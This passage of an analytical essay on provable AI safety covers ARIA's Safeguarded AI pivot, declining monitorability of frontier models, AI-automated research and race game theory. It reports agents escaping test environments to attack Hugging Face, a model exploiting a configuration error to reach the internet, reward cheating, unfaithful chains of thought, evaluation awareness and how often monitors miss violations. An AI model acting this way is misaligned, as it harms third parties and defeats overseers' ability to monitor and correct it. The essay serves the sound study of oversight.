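- unrestricted AI has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and guaranteed systems have a 0.6 percent chance;
- a player who uses only guaranteed systems has a 5 percent chance of winning the race against an unrestricted rival;
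- a player who loses to an unrestricted rival keeps a tenth of the value if there is no catastrophe;
- the restrictions last ten years, during which guaranteed systems earn about 17 percent of what unrestricted AI would.

These are the first player's expected payoffs:

| First player's choice | Rival uses only guaranteed systems | Rival uses unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only guaranteed systems | 0.66 | 0.08 |
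| Unrestricted AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both players use guaranteed systems, neither gains by switching to unrestricted ones, since each gets 0.66 by staying and would get 0.51 by switching. But if the rival is unrestricted, a player gets 0.28 by being unrestricted too and only 0.08 by accepting the restrictions. A player should therefore accept them only if the rival is at least 57 percent likely to do the same, which is why the plan needed a consensus.

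The result depends heavily on the 50 percent risk, which Dalrymple chose to represent having as little confidence as possible either way. If the other assumptions stay the same and the risk is below about 34 percent, each player does better with unrestricted AI whatever the other does. Dalrymple's later figure of 5 to 8 percent is for extinction, which isn't quite the same risk. But if the risk in the game were 8 percent, a player who broke the agreement would get 0.91 instead of 0.66. Somebody would then have to enforce the agreement, because trust would no longer be enough to sustain it.

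### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

At first ARIA followed the plan, funding 22 teams to work on the theory. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine more that would prepare applications. In June 2025 Dalrymple's call for proposals offered £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, for all the machine learning. The money would go to one British nonprofit with excellent security and a board whose sole mission was to serve humanity. Companies and universities could take part only by setting up a separate nonprofit. These precautions made sense because a method for making AI reliably meet any specification would also work for a harmful one.

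ARIA never awarded the grant. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published on November 28, Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection immediately, and the chief executive agreed. The £18 million went to the tools instead.

ARIA then cancelled the second phase of applications in physical industries. It had planned to pick two to four industries in July 2026 and have teams deliver working products or real pilots by the end of 2027. Teams from the first phase could finish their projects. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, succeeded him as director. Her new thesis came out in May 2026, and on May 20 ARIA offered £20 million for work on cybersecurity.

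### ARIA's reasons

Dalrymple cancelled the grant because he thought frontier models were gaining the necessary skills anyway. He said the last four or five had all been more capable than he expected. Later evidence strongly supports him on proofs. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay from ARIA, points out that the AI behind the verified zlib library had no special training in proving theorems.

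But the grant would also have paid for AI that helps experts build world models, and for controllers that are easy to verify. AI companies have good reasons to make their models better at proofs, which help with code and mathematics. They have much less reason to train a power grid controller that others can verify. Dalrymple's argument is therefore strong for proof search but weaker for the rest of the work.

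ARIA dropped the physical industries because, it says, rapid progress falsified the hypothesis that high-risk *dual-use* AI, which people can use for both good and harm, might not be made openly available. The plan had been to keep powerful models in a secure facility and release only narrow products with guarantees, which would be much less dangerous than a chatbot that answers anyone. But locking up a dangerous model doesn't stop criminals if they can use one elsewhere.

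"Falsified" is too strong. Anthropic delayed the public release of its Claude Mythos model after the model found thousands of vulnerabilities in common software, as Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* reported in April 2026. So a developer can hold back a dangerous model, at least for a while, but the delay helps only if defenders use the time to fix their software. On October 22, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This is a good argument for spending more on software security, but it doesn't make a safe grid controller any less useful to the company that runs the grid.

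According to the new thesis, timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely. Events since then fit this judgement. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had resumed its tests by October. If close allies can disagree over who may test a model, rivals are a long way from agreeing to use only guaranteed systems.

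This reason is somewhat circular, because the demonstrations were supposed to make agreement more likely. ARIA's best defense is that the first pilots were not due until the end of 2027, and a successful one would then have had to persuade the world's governments and AI companies while the models kept improving.

### The toolkit

The surviving part of the programme is an open-source toolkit for writing and checking proofs about complex systems. Ammann wants it to let a small human team direct and audit many AI agents.

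It starts with a common language for models. In the imaginary power grid, stations fail suddenly, demand changes continuously, the weather is partly random and the controller is a neural network. Engineers have separate mathematical languages for most of these things, and the theory teams are looking for a way to combine them. Engineers could then connect a model of an epidemic to a model of the grid, for example, to account for how a lockdown changes electricity use.

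The next component is a database that can reject a new entry unless it comes with a valid proof. Each AI agent would work on its own copy, and the database would merge the results. If two agents made incompatible changes, it would identify the condition they violated, whereas ordinary tools for merging code show only which lines differ. It would not have to recheck everything when new facts were added.

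People would still have to decide what to prove. Ammann therefore wants software that helps them write specifications and points out hidden assumptions and surprising cases. She is also funding social scientists to study how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable. She compares the whole project to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases. The comparison is ambitious, but it also suggests the benefits could take a long time, since other people spent decades building the database industry on that theory.

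### Attack and defense in eight weeks

The cybersecurity projects are meant to show what AI and formal verification can already do. ARIA planned to give three to six "blue teams" about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build important pieces of software with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties. The work runs in cycles of eight weeks:

1. For six weeks, a blue team builds a component and proves that it meets a stated specification.
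2. For one week, an independent "red team", which has been able to watch the work throughout, tries to break it.
3. In the last week, the blue team studies the attacks and chooses its next target with ARIA.

ARIA includes attackers because a valid proof can still rest on an incomplete specification or a false assumption. Adding attackers tests a system better than a proof alone, but a week without a successful attack would not prove the system secure.

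Dalrymple's favorite idea in November 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Many connections in these systems used to run over dedicated wires and now run over the internet. A firewall controls which messages get through, so engineers can write an exact specification for much of what it does.

ARIA claims that a robust defense against purely technical attacks would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year to the world. ARIA starts from a European Commission estimate that cybercrime cost £5 trillion in 2020, and estimates that 30 to 40 percent of this cost comes from attacks that do not rely on tricking people or on compromised suppliers. The claim holds only if verified software stops nearly all of these attacks. That would require replacing an enormous amount of existing code, and some attackers would switch to methods that proofs don't cover,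 such as tricking employees into giving away passwords.

### Retreat or better use

The new programme can be seen as a retreat. Dalrymple set out to prove that an AI system controlling part of the physical world would not cause harm. A blue team proves that software meets its specification. That proof is not evidence about the AI that helped write the software. All that remains of the political purpose is Ammann's hope that working examples will change what governments and engineers believe is possible.

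The other reading is that ARIA found a better use for the same tools. Making society resilient to rogue AI was already one of Dalrymple's goals in 2024. Software is also easier to specify than an epidemic or a supply chain, and engineers find out sooner whether an idea works. At least one of the new cybersecurity projects is about containing AI agents, which is close to the original idea.

For the goal of resilience, the second reading is more convincing. Verified software can protect a water company even if no AI developer changes its plans, whereas the original strategy depended on developers and governments cooperating.

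However, the programme has so far failed to change how companies build frontier AI. Progress at those companies led ARIA to change its plans, and there is no sign that ARIA influenced the companies. ARIA stopped before anyone could find out whether a grid operator would choose a gatekeeper over an ordinary AI controller, so the failure doesn't prove that gatekeepers are impractical.

Dalrymple still sees a way to influence the companies. He expects them to train models on the open-source tools, because a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests. Such training would probably make the models better at proving programs correct, but the models themselves would be no easier to verify.

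### Results so far

The drug supply chain project has the clearest results of those in physical industries. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built a library of mathematical models and identified the most promising uses for AI with guarantees. The team is now working with companies to build and test products. This is useful groundwork, but ARIA's account gives no figures for money saved or drugs delivered on time.

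On the theory side, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a funded project, published a paper in April 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a system stays within safe limits. If engineers can build such a function for a whole grid from simpler ones for its parts, they don't have to analyze the whole grid at once. By August ARIA had closed some of the theory projects and was continuing others. In October it was still building and testing the toolkit.

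ARIA has also chosen eight cybersecurity projects, more than it had planned. They include work on confining AI agents and on protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. The first cycle was due to begin on September 1, and ARIA's October description gives the projects' aims but no results. In December ARIA was still accepting applications but had not set a date for the next round of decisions.

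Meanwhile, the British government announced in October another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models before their release. That is about twice the budget of the entire Safeguarded AI programme.

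## Whether frontier systems are becoming easier or harder to verify

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also been measuring how well people can oversee frontier models. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, output and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make oversight possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

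Monitoring is a much lower standard than proof, but both require a statement of what would count as wrong and something that people or programs can examine. A system that is getting harder to monitor is therefore unlikely to be getting easier to prove things about.

Five measures show which way development is heading. The table gives a verdict on each for late 2026.

| Measure | Verification gets easier if | Direction |
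|---|---|---|
| Specification | a larger share of what systems do has an exact requirement | Unclear: AI produces more checkable code and mathematics, but nobody has published the share |
| Readability | people can follow a model's reasoning | Away, although monitoring tools have improved |
| Unsupervised work | agents do short, narrow tasks between human checks | Away, at a disputed speed |
| Measurement | tests can still find the limits of a model's abilities | Away, although METR has added longer tasks |
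| Self-construction | people design each new model and understand the changes | Away, mostly on developers' own figures |

### Answers a machine can check

Specification is the measure most favorable to provable safety. Developers now do much of their training on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem many times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to this kind of training. Such training works less well where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

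In November, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, added tasks that require judgment and found that models were weaker at them. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI is therefore strongest in the areas where exact specifications are easiest to write, which favors vericoding.

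But this training makes only the outputs easier to check, not the model itself. Suppose two networks solve the same thousand training problems, but only one would also give honest business advice. The checker gives both a perfect score, so nothing in the training favors the honest one.

Christiano (2026), who co-invented the method of training models on human feedback, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that today's training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Penalizing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. A sound proof checker prevents cheating on the proofs it checks, but the same model also does work for which no checker exists.

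Nobody knows how much of frontier systems' work has an exact specification. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that benchmarks favor tasks a program can mark, while real work is messier, so benchmarks probably exaggerate that share. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked "establishing" formal verification of security properties ninth among the most important priorities for AI security, and this wording suggests that little such verification exists yet. The amount of output with an exact specification is certainly growing, but so is the rest of what these systems produce, so the share could be rising or falling.

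### Reasoning that people can read

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A person or another AI can read this text, called the *chain of thought*, for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Bengio, called this a promising but possibly fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

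In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over their written reasoning, which made it better evidence of how they reached their answers. But six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had more control over its written reasoning. The model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. These findings come largely from adversarial tests rather than ordinary use, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in the text. In November, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted the system card for the next version, which was even harder to monitor in some tests.

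OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. If the model really behaves better, that partly makes up for the loss, but the number of flags also depends on how much the monitor catches. If a monitor catches 80 of one model's 100 incidents and then raises 40 flags about the next model, the second model may have had 50 incidents, caught at the same rate, or 100 incidents, of which the monitor missed 60. Astra also does better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, which makes the first explanation more likely, but a low count is weaker evidence when the monitor can read less.

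One reason for the decline is that models no longer need to write down as much of their reasoning, so anyone relying on the written steps sees less of it. AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

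A network's design may also affect how hard it is to verify. OpenAI built part of Astra with a technique called recurrent depth, which Kahn explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (2026). In an ordinary language model, information passes through all the layers once before the model writes a word or part of a word, and the text so far then goes back in at the start. With recurrent depth, a block of layers feeds its output back into itself several times before the model writes anything. Each pass can do some of the reasoning, but its output is a list of numbers that people cannot read. Studies have found that such models can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing, so other developers have a good reason to copy the technique and extend it.

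OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of recurrent depth to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a later OpenAI paper, partly supports him. The researchers found that models better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing, but that some architectural changes improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Reasoning without writing and controlling the chain of thought are both imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they conclude that chain-of-thought monitoring will become harder as models become more intelligent.

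*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of one of these causes, presenting readable reasoning as a possible unintended by-product of training on checkable answers. The two views are compatible, because a model could write clearer reasoning by default and also be better at changing it when told to.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25 percent of the time. AISI later had GPT-6.2 Astra review records of simulated security work by GPT-6 Astra. The reviewer missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full chain of thought. Nobody has explained the difference,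 and the system card doesn't give the number of records. AISI suspects that models from the same family may share blind spots. Other researchers have found cases in which the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not.

The best evidence in the other direction comes from monitors that don't rely on what a model writes. OpenAI now uses *activation probes*, which look for known patterns in a network's internal activity, as the first of several layers of monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through the new system. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. It also flagged a new incident in September within 15 minutes, which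 was a fairer test because the designers already knew about the Hugging Face attack. This is progress in oversight, but an alarm that usually works is still statistical evidence, and the probes don't turn a network's reasoning into steps that anyone could use in a proof.

### How long agents work alone

The Singapore Consensus by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) reports that developers released agents much faster in 2025 and gave them more autonomy. AISI's leaders included internal OpenAI figures in a letter to the British prime minister on November 30, summarized on the Russian news page that carried *Гипотеза Римана*. At the start of the year, the average OpenAI researcher directed about half a working day's worth of AI work each day. By autumn, it was almost six days' worth. A researcher who did nothing but review could have spent about two hours checking each hour's worth of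 work in January, but only about ten minutes by autumn.

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which an AI model succeeds half the time. METR's January 2026 table listed 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to a fifth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's later result of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Newsroom America, the original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months.

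METR's chart measures what agents can do, not how long people leave them alone, and few people would leave a task unattended if it failed half the time. Naam compares the chart with real work inside OpenAI, using a success rate of 80 percent. From June to October, the length of task that agents could handle there grew far more slowly than in forecasts that extend METR's chart. His data are a good reason to doubt those forecasts, but the direction is the same, since tasks still got longer and researchers still handed over more work.

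### What tests can still measure

METR described the result for Mythos Preview as at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. It warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so it could not have said with any confidence whether the next model's horizon was 20 hours or 60. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented METR's new results, including some on much longer and more open-ended tasks, and still concluded that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

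Longer tasks are only a temporary solution. If horizons keep doubling every four months, tasks ten times as long will be long enough for only about 13 months. A task ten times as long as a 16-hour one takes 160 hours, or four working weeks. To measure that time directly, METR would have to pay several skilled people to spend a month on the task. For its longest tasks, it uses estimates instead.

The human completion times used to calculate METR's time horizons are already a weak point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move each horizon by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 16 hours could then mean anything from 7 to 37 hours. *On the estimation and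 validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's chart is good evidence that capabilities are rising quickly, but a poor basis for concluding that a given model lacks a given capability, which many safety cases have to show.

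Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that models also reach top scores within months on other evaluations that were meant to stay difficult for years.

A test also loses value if the model recognizes it. OpenAI checked six models for written remarks that they might be in an evaluation. Depending on the model, such remarks appeared in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent in real coding work, according to Exame. If models can tell tests from real use this often, good behavior in a test is weaker evidence about real use, though a remark doesn't prove that suspicion changed the model's behavior. Bengio and colleagues list evaluation awareness among the behaviors that have become a major challenge for safety testing.

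Proof would avoid this problem, because a theorem about every input holds whether or not a model detects that it is being tested. Less reliable testing makes proof more valuable but doesn't make it easier.

### When AI builds its successor

In mid-2026 Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck. In August, by Anthropic's count, Claude led 26 percent of the company's research tasks under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. AI was substantially involved in more than 90 percent of the research, and none of the work on new models was fully autonomous. Anthropic reported all these figures itself, and said in September that it had used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 percent.

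Anthropic let METR, an outside organization, study its internal data and interview its staff for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's caveats: the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, the scores come from tasks that are easy to verify and so may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

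The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but withholding the evidence makes it harder for outsiders to verify how developers build these systems, as well as what the systems do.

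Even people with access to the evidence disagree about how far automation has gone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, published in November, thezvi objected, given METR's estimate, to Anthropic's decision that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. OpenAI, by contrast, said that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its own policy.

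AISI warns in its letter that partial automation can be dangerous too. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and a mistake those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Bengio and colleagues report that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations.

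Faster redesign also shortens the useful life of any proof about a particular model, because the proof covers one exact set of weights and further training changes them. Suppose someone invents a way to verify a frontier model in three months. The proof would be useful for nine months if developers replace each model after a year, but for only one month if they replace it after four. The four-month case is close to current practice, since Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A three-month proof begun in July would have been finished after the model's second successor.

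AI might speed up the search for proofs as much as it speeds up model design, and developers could then verify each new model. But a redesigned model may also need new specifications and assumptions. People would have to review those, and review is already the slowest step at Anthropic.

A proof about the software around a model lasts longer than a proof about the model itself. Engineers can put next month's model in the same verified container, and the proof about which machines the model can reach still holds. They would have to shorten the list of reachable machines if the new model could do more damage with them.

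## What releases, pauses and rivalry show about developers' choices

Verifying the software around a model takes time and money, as most safety measures do. Whether a developer does this work depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do, and people disagree about whether competition makes such work more or less likely.

### Trapped rivals or demanding customers

Some argue that competition makes developers less careful than they might all prefer to be. A developer that slows down alone loses customers, staff and investors to its rivals, so each one drops any safety measure the others don't take. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter asking developers to pause training of their most powerful models for six months. None did, and Tegmark later said that many executives had privately wanted a pause but felt that no company could pause alone.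 Russell, who signed the letter, doesn't expect companies to build safe AI without regulation. A rule that applied to every developer would remove the competitive advantage of skipping safety work.

Competition can lead conscientious companies to take risks too. If such a company falls far behind, the most capable models will come from developers who care less about safety, so it can argue that taking risks to keep up is the responsible choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom.

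Others think safety is part of what customers pay for. A company that gives an agent access to its accounts wants the agent to follow instructions, and will leave a supplier whose agents don't. In his essay on AI safety, Barak describes the view that people will spend more to make AI reliable as they use it for more important work. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put it more strongly in September 2026, writing that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind", according to Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. He added that companies are liable for harm their systems cause. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports his main example, that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to wait.

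Barak himself thinks the market view is only partly right, because markets and institutions adapt slowly and AI is changing fast. It is also limited because customers pay for safety that they can observe and that protects them, rather than third parties such as Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked.

### A game with two developers

A small example shows where the two views part. Suppose two developers share a market worth 100. Verifying a model costs 10 and delays its release. If both verify, or neither does, they split the market equally. If only one verifies, the other gets there first and takes 80. A developer that skips verification also loses 20, on average, to accidents, lawsuits and customers who leave. These are the first developer's payoffs:

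| First developer's choice | Rival verifies | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | 50 − 10 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Skip | 80 − 20 = 60 | 50 − 20 = 30 |

Whatever the rival does, the first developer earns 20 more by skipping verification. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip it and earn 30 each, although each would earn 40 if both verified. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing in a similar table before arguing against it.

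If skipping verification lowers the careless developer's payoff by 50 instead of 20, skipping yields 30 or 0, while verifying still yields 40 or 10. Both developers then verify without anyone forcing them. They switch to verifying once the loss from skipping exceeds 40. Much of the disagreement between the two views is about the size of this loss, which nobody has measured for real developers.

The risk of a loss discourages developers from skipping verification only when the loss falls specifically on those who skip. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety move faster but bear the risk themselves, so a big enough risk can discourage them. A catastrophe that hits everyone may not, however severe it is. Suppose each of two developers loses 1,000 if either skips verification. If the rival is going to skip anyway, the first developer gets −990 by verifying and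 −970 by skipping, so it is still 20 better off skipping. That difference would be the same if the catastrophe were a hundred times worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race of this kind, in which players rush ahead as if the danger did not exist, however large it is.

But if the rival verifies, the first developer gets 40 by verifying and −940 by skipping. Each developer's choice therefore depends heavily on what it expects the other to do. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, a developer can't treat its rival's choice as fixed, and a credible promise to be careful can improve its own prospects.

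### More teams and better information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much risk competitors would take in a single race to build the first powerful AI. The model works as follows:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
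- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A large μ means skill mostly decides the race, and a small μ means a team can gain a lot by taking risks.

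Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. In the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, the team has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss:

*s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

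(If this comes to more than 1, the team takes full precautions.) More teams or more enmity mean less safety. With μ at 2, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
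| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous here, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's caution depends on its margin over the second team, since it can take full precautions and still win only if it is well ahead. However, adding teams can reduce the danger in some cases, such as when skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability. The winner is then more likely to be a team that didn't need shortcuts.

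Frontier developers' situation most resembles the last column. They can test each other's released models and compare scores, though they know less about models still in training. Unlike the race in the model, the real one has no single finish line. A developer that falls behind in September can lead in November, and it also has customers, courts and its reputation to consider.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams, encouraging them to merge, and favoring technologies where taking risks brings little advantage. Faster verification would help reduce that advantage. If it took a week instead of a few months, a developer would gain much less by skipping it.

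### Seven weeks in the lead

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the lead on its capability index lasted a median of about seven weeks. If a developer finished a model good enough to take the lead and then spent 13 weeks verifying it, at the median pace a rival would release a better model in week 7, and another model would overtake that one in week 14. The verified model would therefore come out six weeks after the first of these models and about a week before the second.

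If verification took three weeks, the developer would still have about four weeks in the lead. If all developers waited 13 weeks, none would lose its place, which is why people who believe in the trap want rules that apply to everyone. The developer could also avoid most of the delay by verifying the container around its models once, then reusing it.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that in those eleven weeks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat the older model on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat it on the overall index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, that index gave Fable 65 points, the new Astra 62 and Carbon 60. The old Astra was at about the same level as OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol,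 which scored 57. If a developer had finished a model as good as the old Astra in September and spent those eleven weeks verifying it, the model would have launched well behind the leaders.

It is less clear whether that would have ruined the developer. OpenAI's new flagship wasn't first on this index either, and the company advertised its price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the model beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work at 5 percent of the cost. The comparison is OpenAI's own and leaves out nine tasks on which Fable had switched to a substitute model. Customers evidently care about more than the top score, so a late model with a convincing guarantee might still find buyers, but it would have to compete with rivals that had become cheaper and better in those weeks.

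### A promise that depends on rivals

The clearest evidence for the trap is a policy change Anthropic made in February 2026. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough for its models. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

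A conditional promise can have value, because in both the game above and Dalrymple's, a careful player's best choice can depend on what its rival does. But Anthropic's condition is hard to meet when a typical lead lasts seven weeks. The new policy allows a pause when pausing would set the company back least, and releases the company from its promise in a close race, where *Racing to the Precipice* predicts the most risk-taking.

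The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which experts grade leading developers, also gives some evidence for the trap. In the December 2025 edition, overall grades ranged from C+ to D−, and no company got better than a D for "existential safety", which covers preparations for keeping control of extremely powerful AI. The institute campaigns for regulation, so it isn't a neutral judge, and low grades don't explain why companies do so little. The range of overall grades also shows that companies in the same race behaved quite differently, so competition doesn't dictate everything they do.

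### The pauses

After February, several developers took on burdens that their rivals did not have to share. The first was OpenAI, which on July 20 shut down the service that ran code for its training after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber abilities. On August 18 the company was still holding back its largest planned training run. It says that the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays" but has published no figure except its estimate of the computing that monitoring uses.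 It also says that some research continued.

On September 20 a research model exploited a configuration error and got limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* confirms that this pause ended on October 1, though OpenAI did not announce this until October 23.

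OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The replacement came about seven weeks later, a delay roughly as long as a typical lead over rivals.

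Anthropic showed similar restraint. After its models broke into outside organizations during tests, it stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Meta delayed Muse for longer, but it was not in the lead and so had less to lose by waiting.

These decisions refute the strict version of the trap, in which a developer accepts no disadvantage that its rivals avoid. They fit the payoff table quite well if carelessness now hurts the developer itself more than it used to. An agent that ignores its instructions is hard to sell, and one that attacks other companies can get its developer sued. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing models without the necessary safeguards. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster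 Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that the suit cites the Hugging Face attack.

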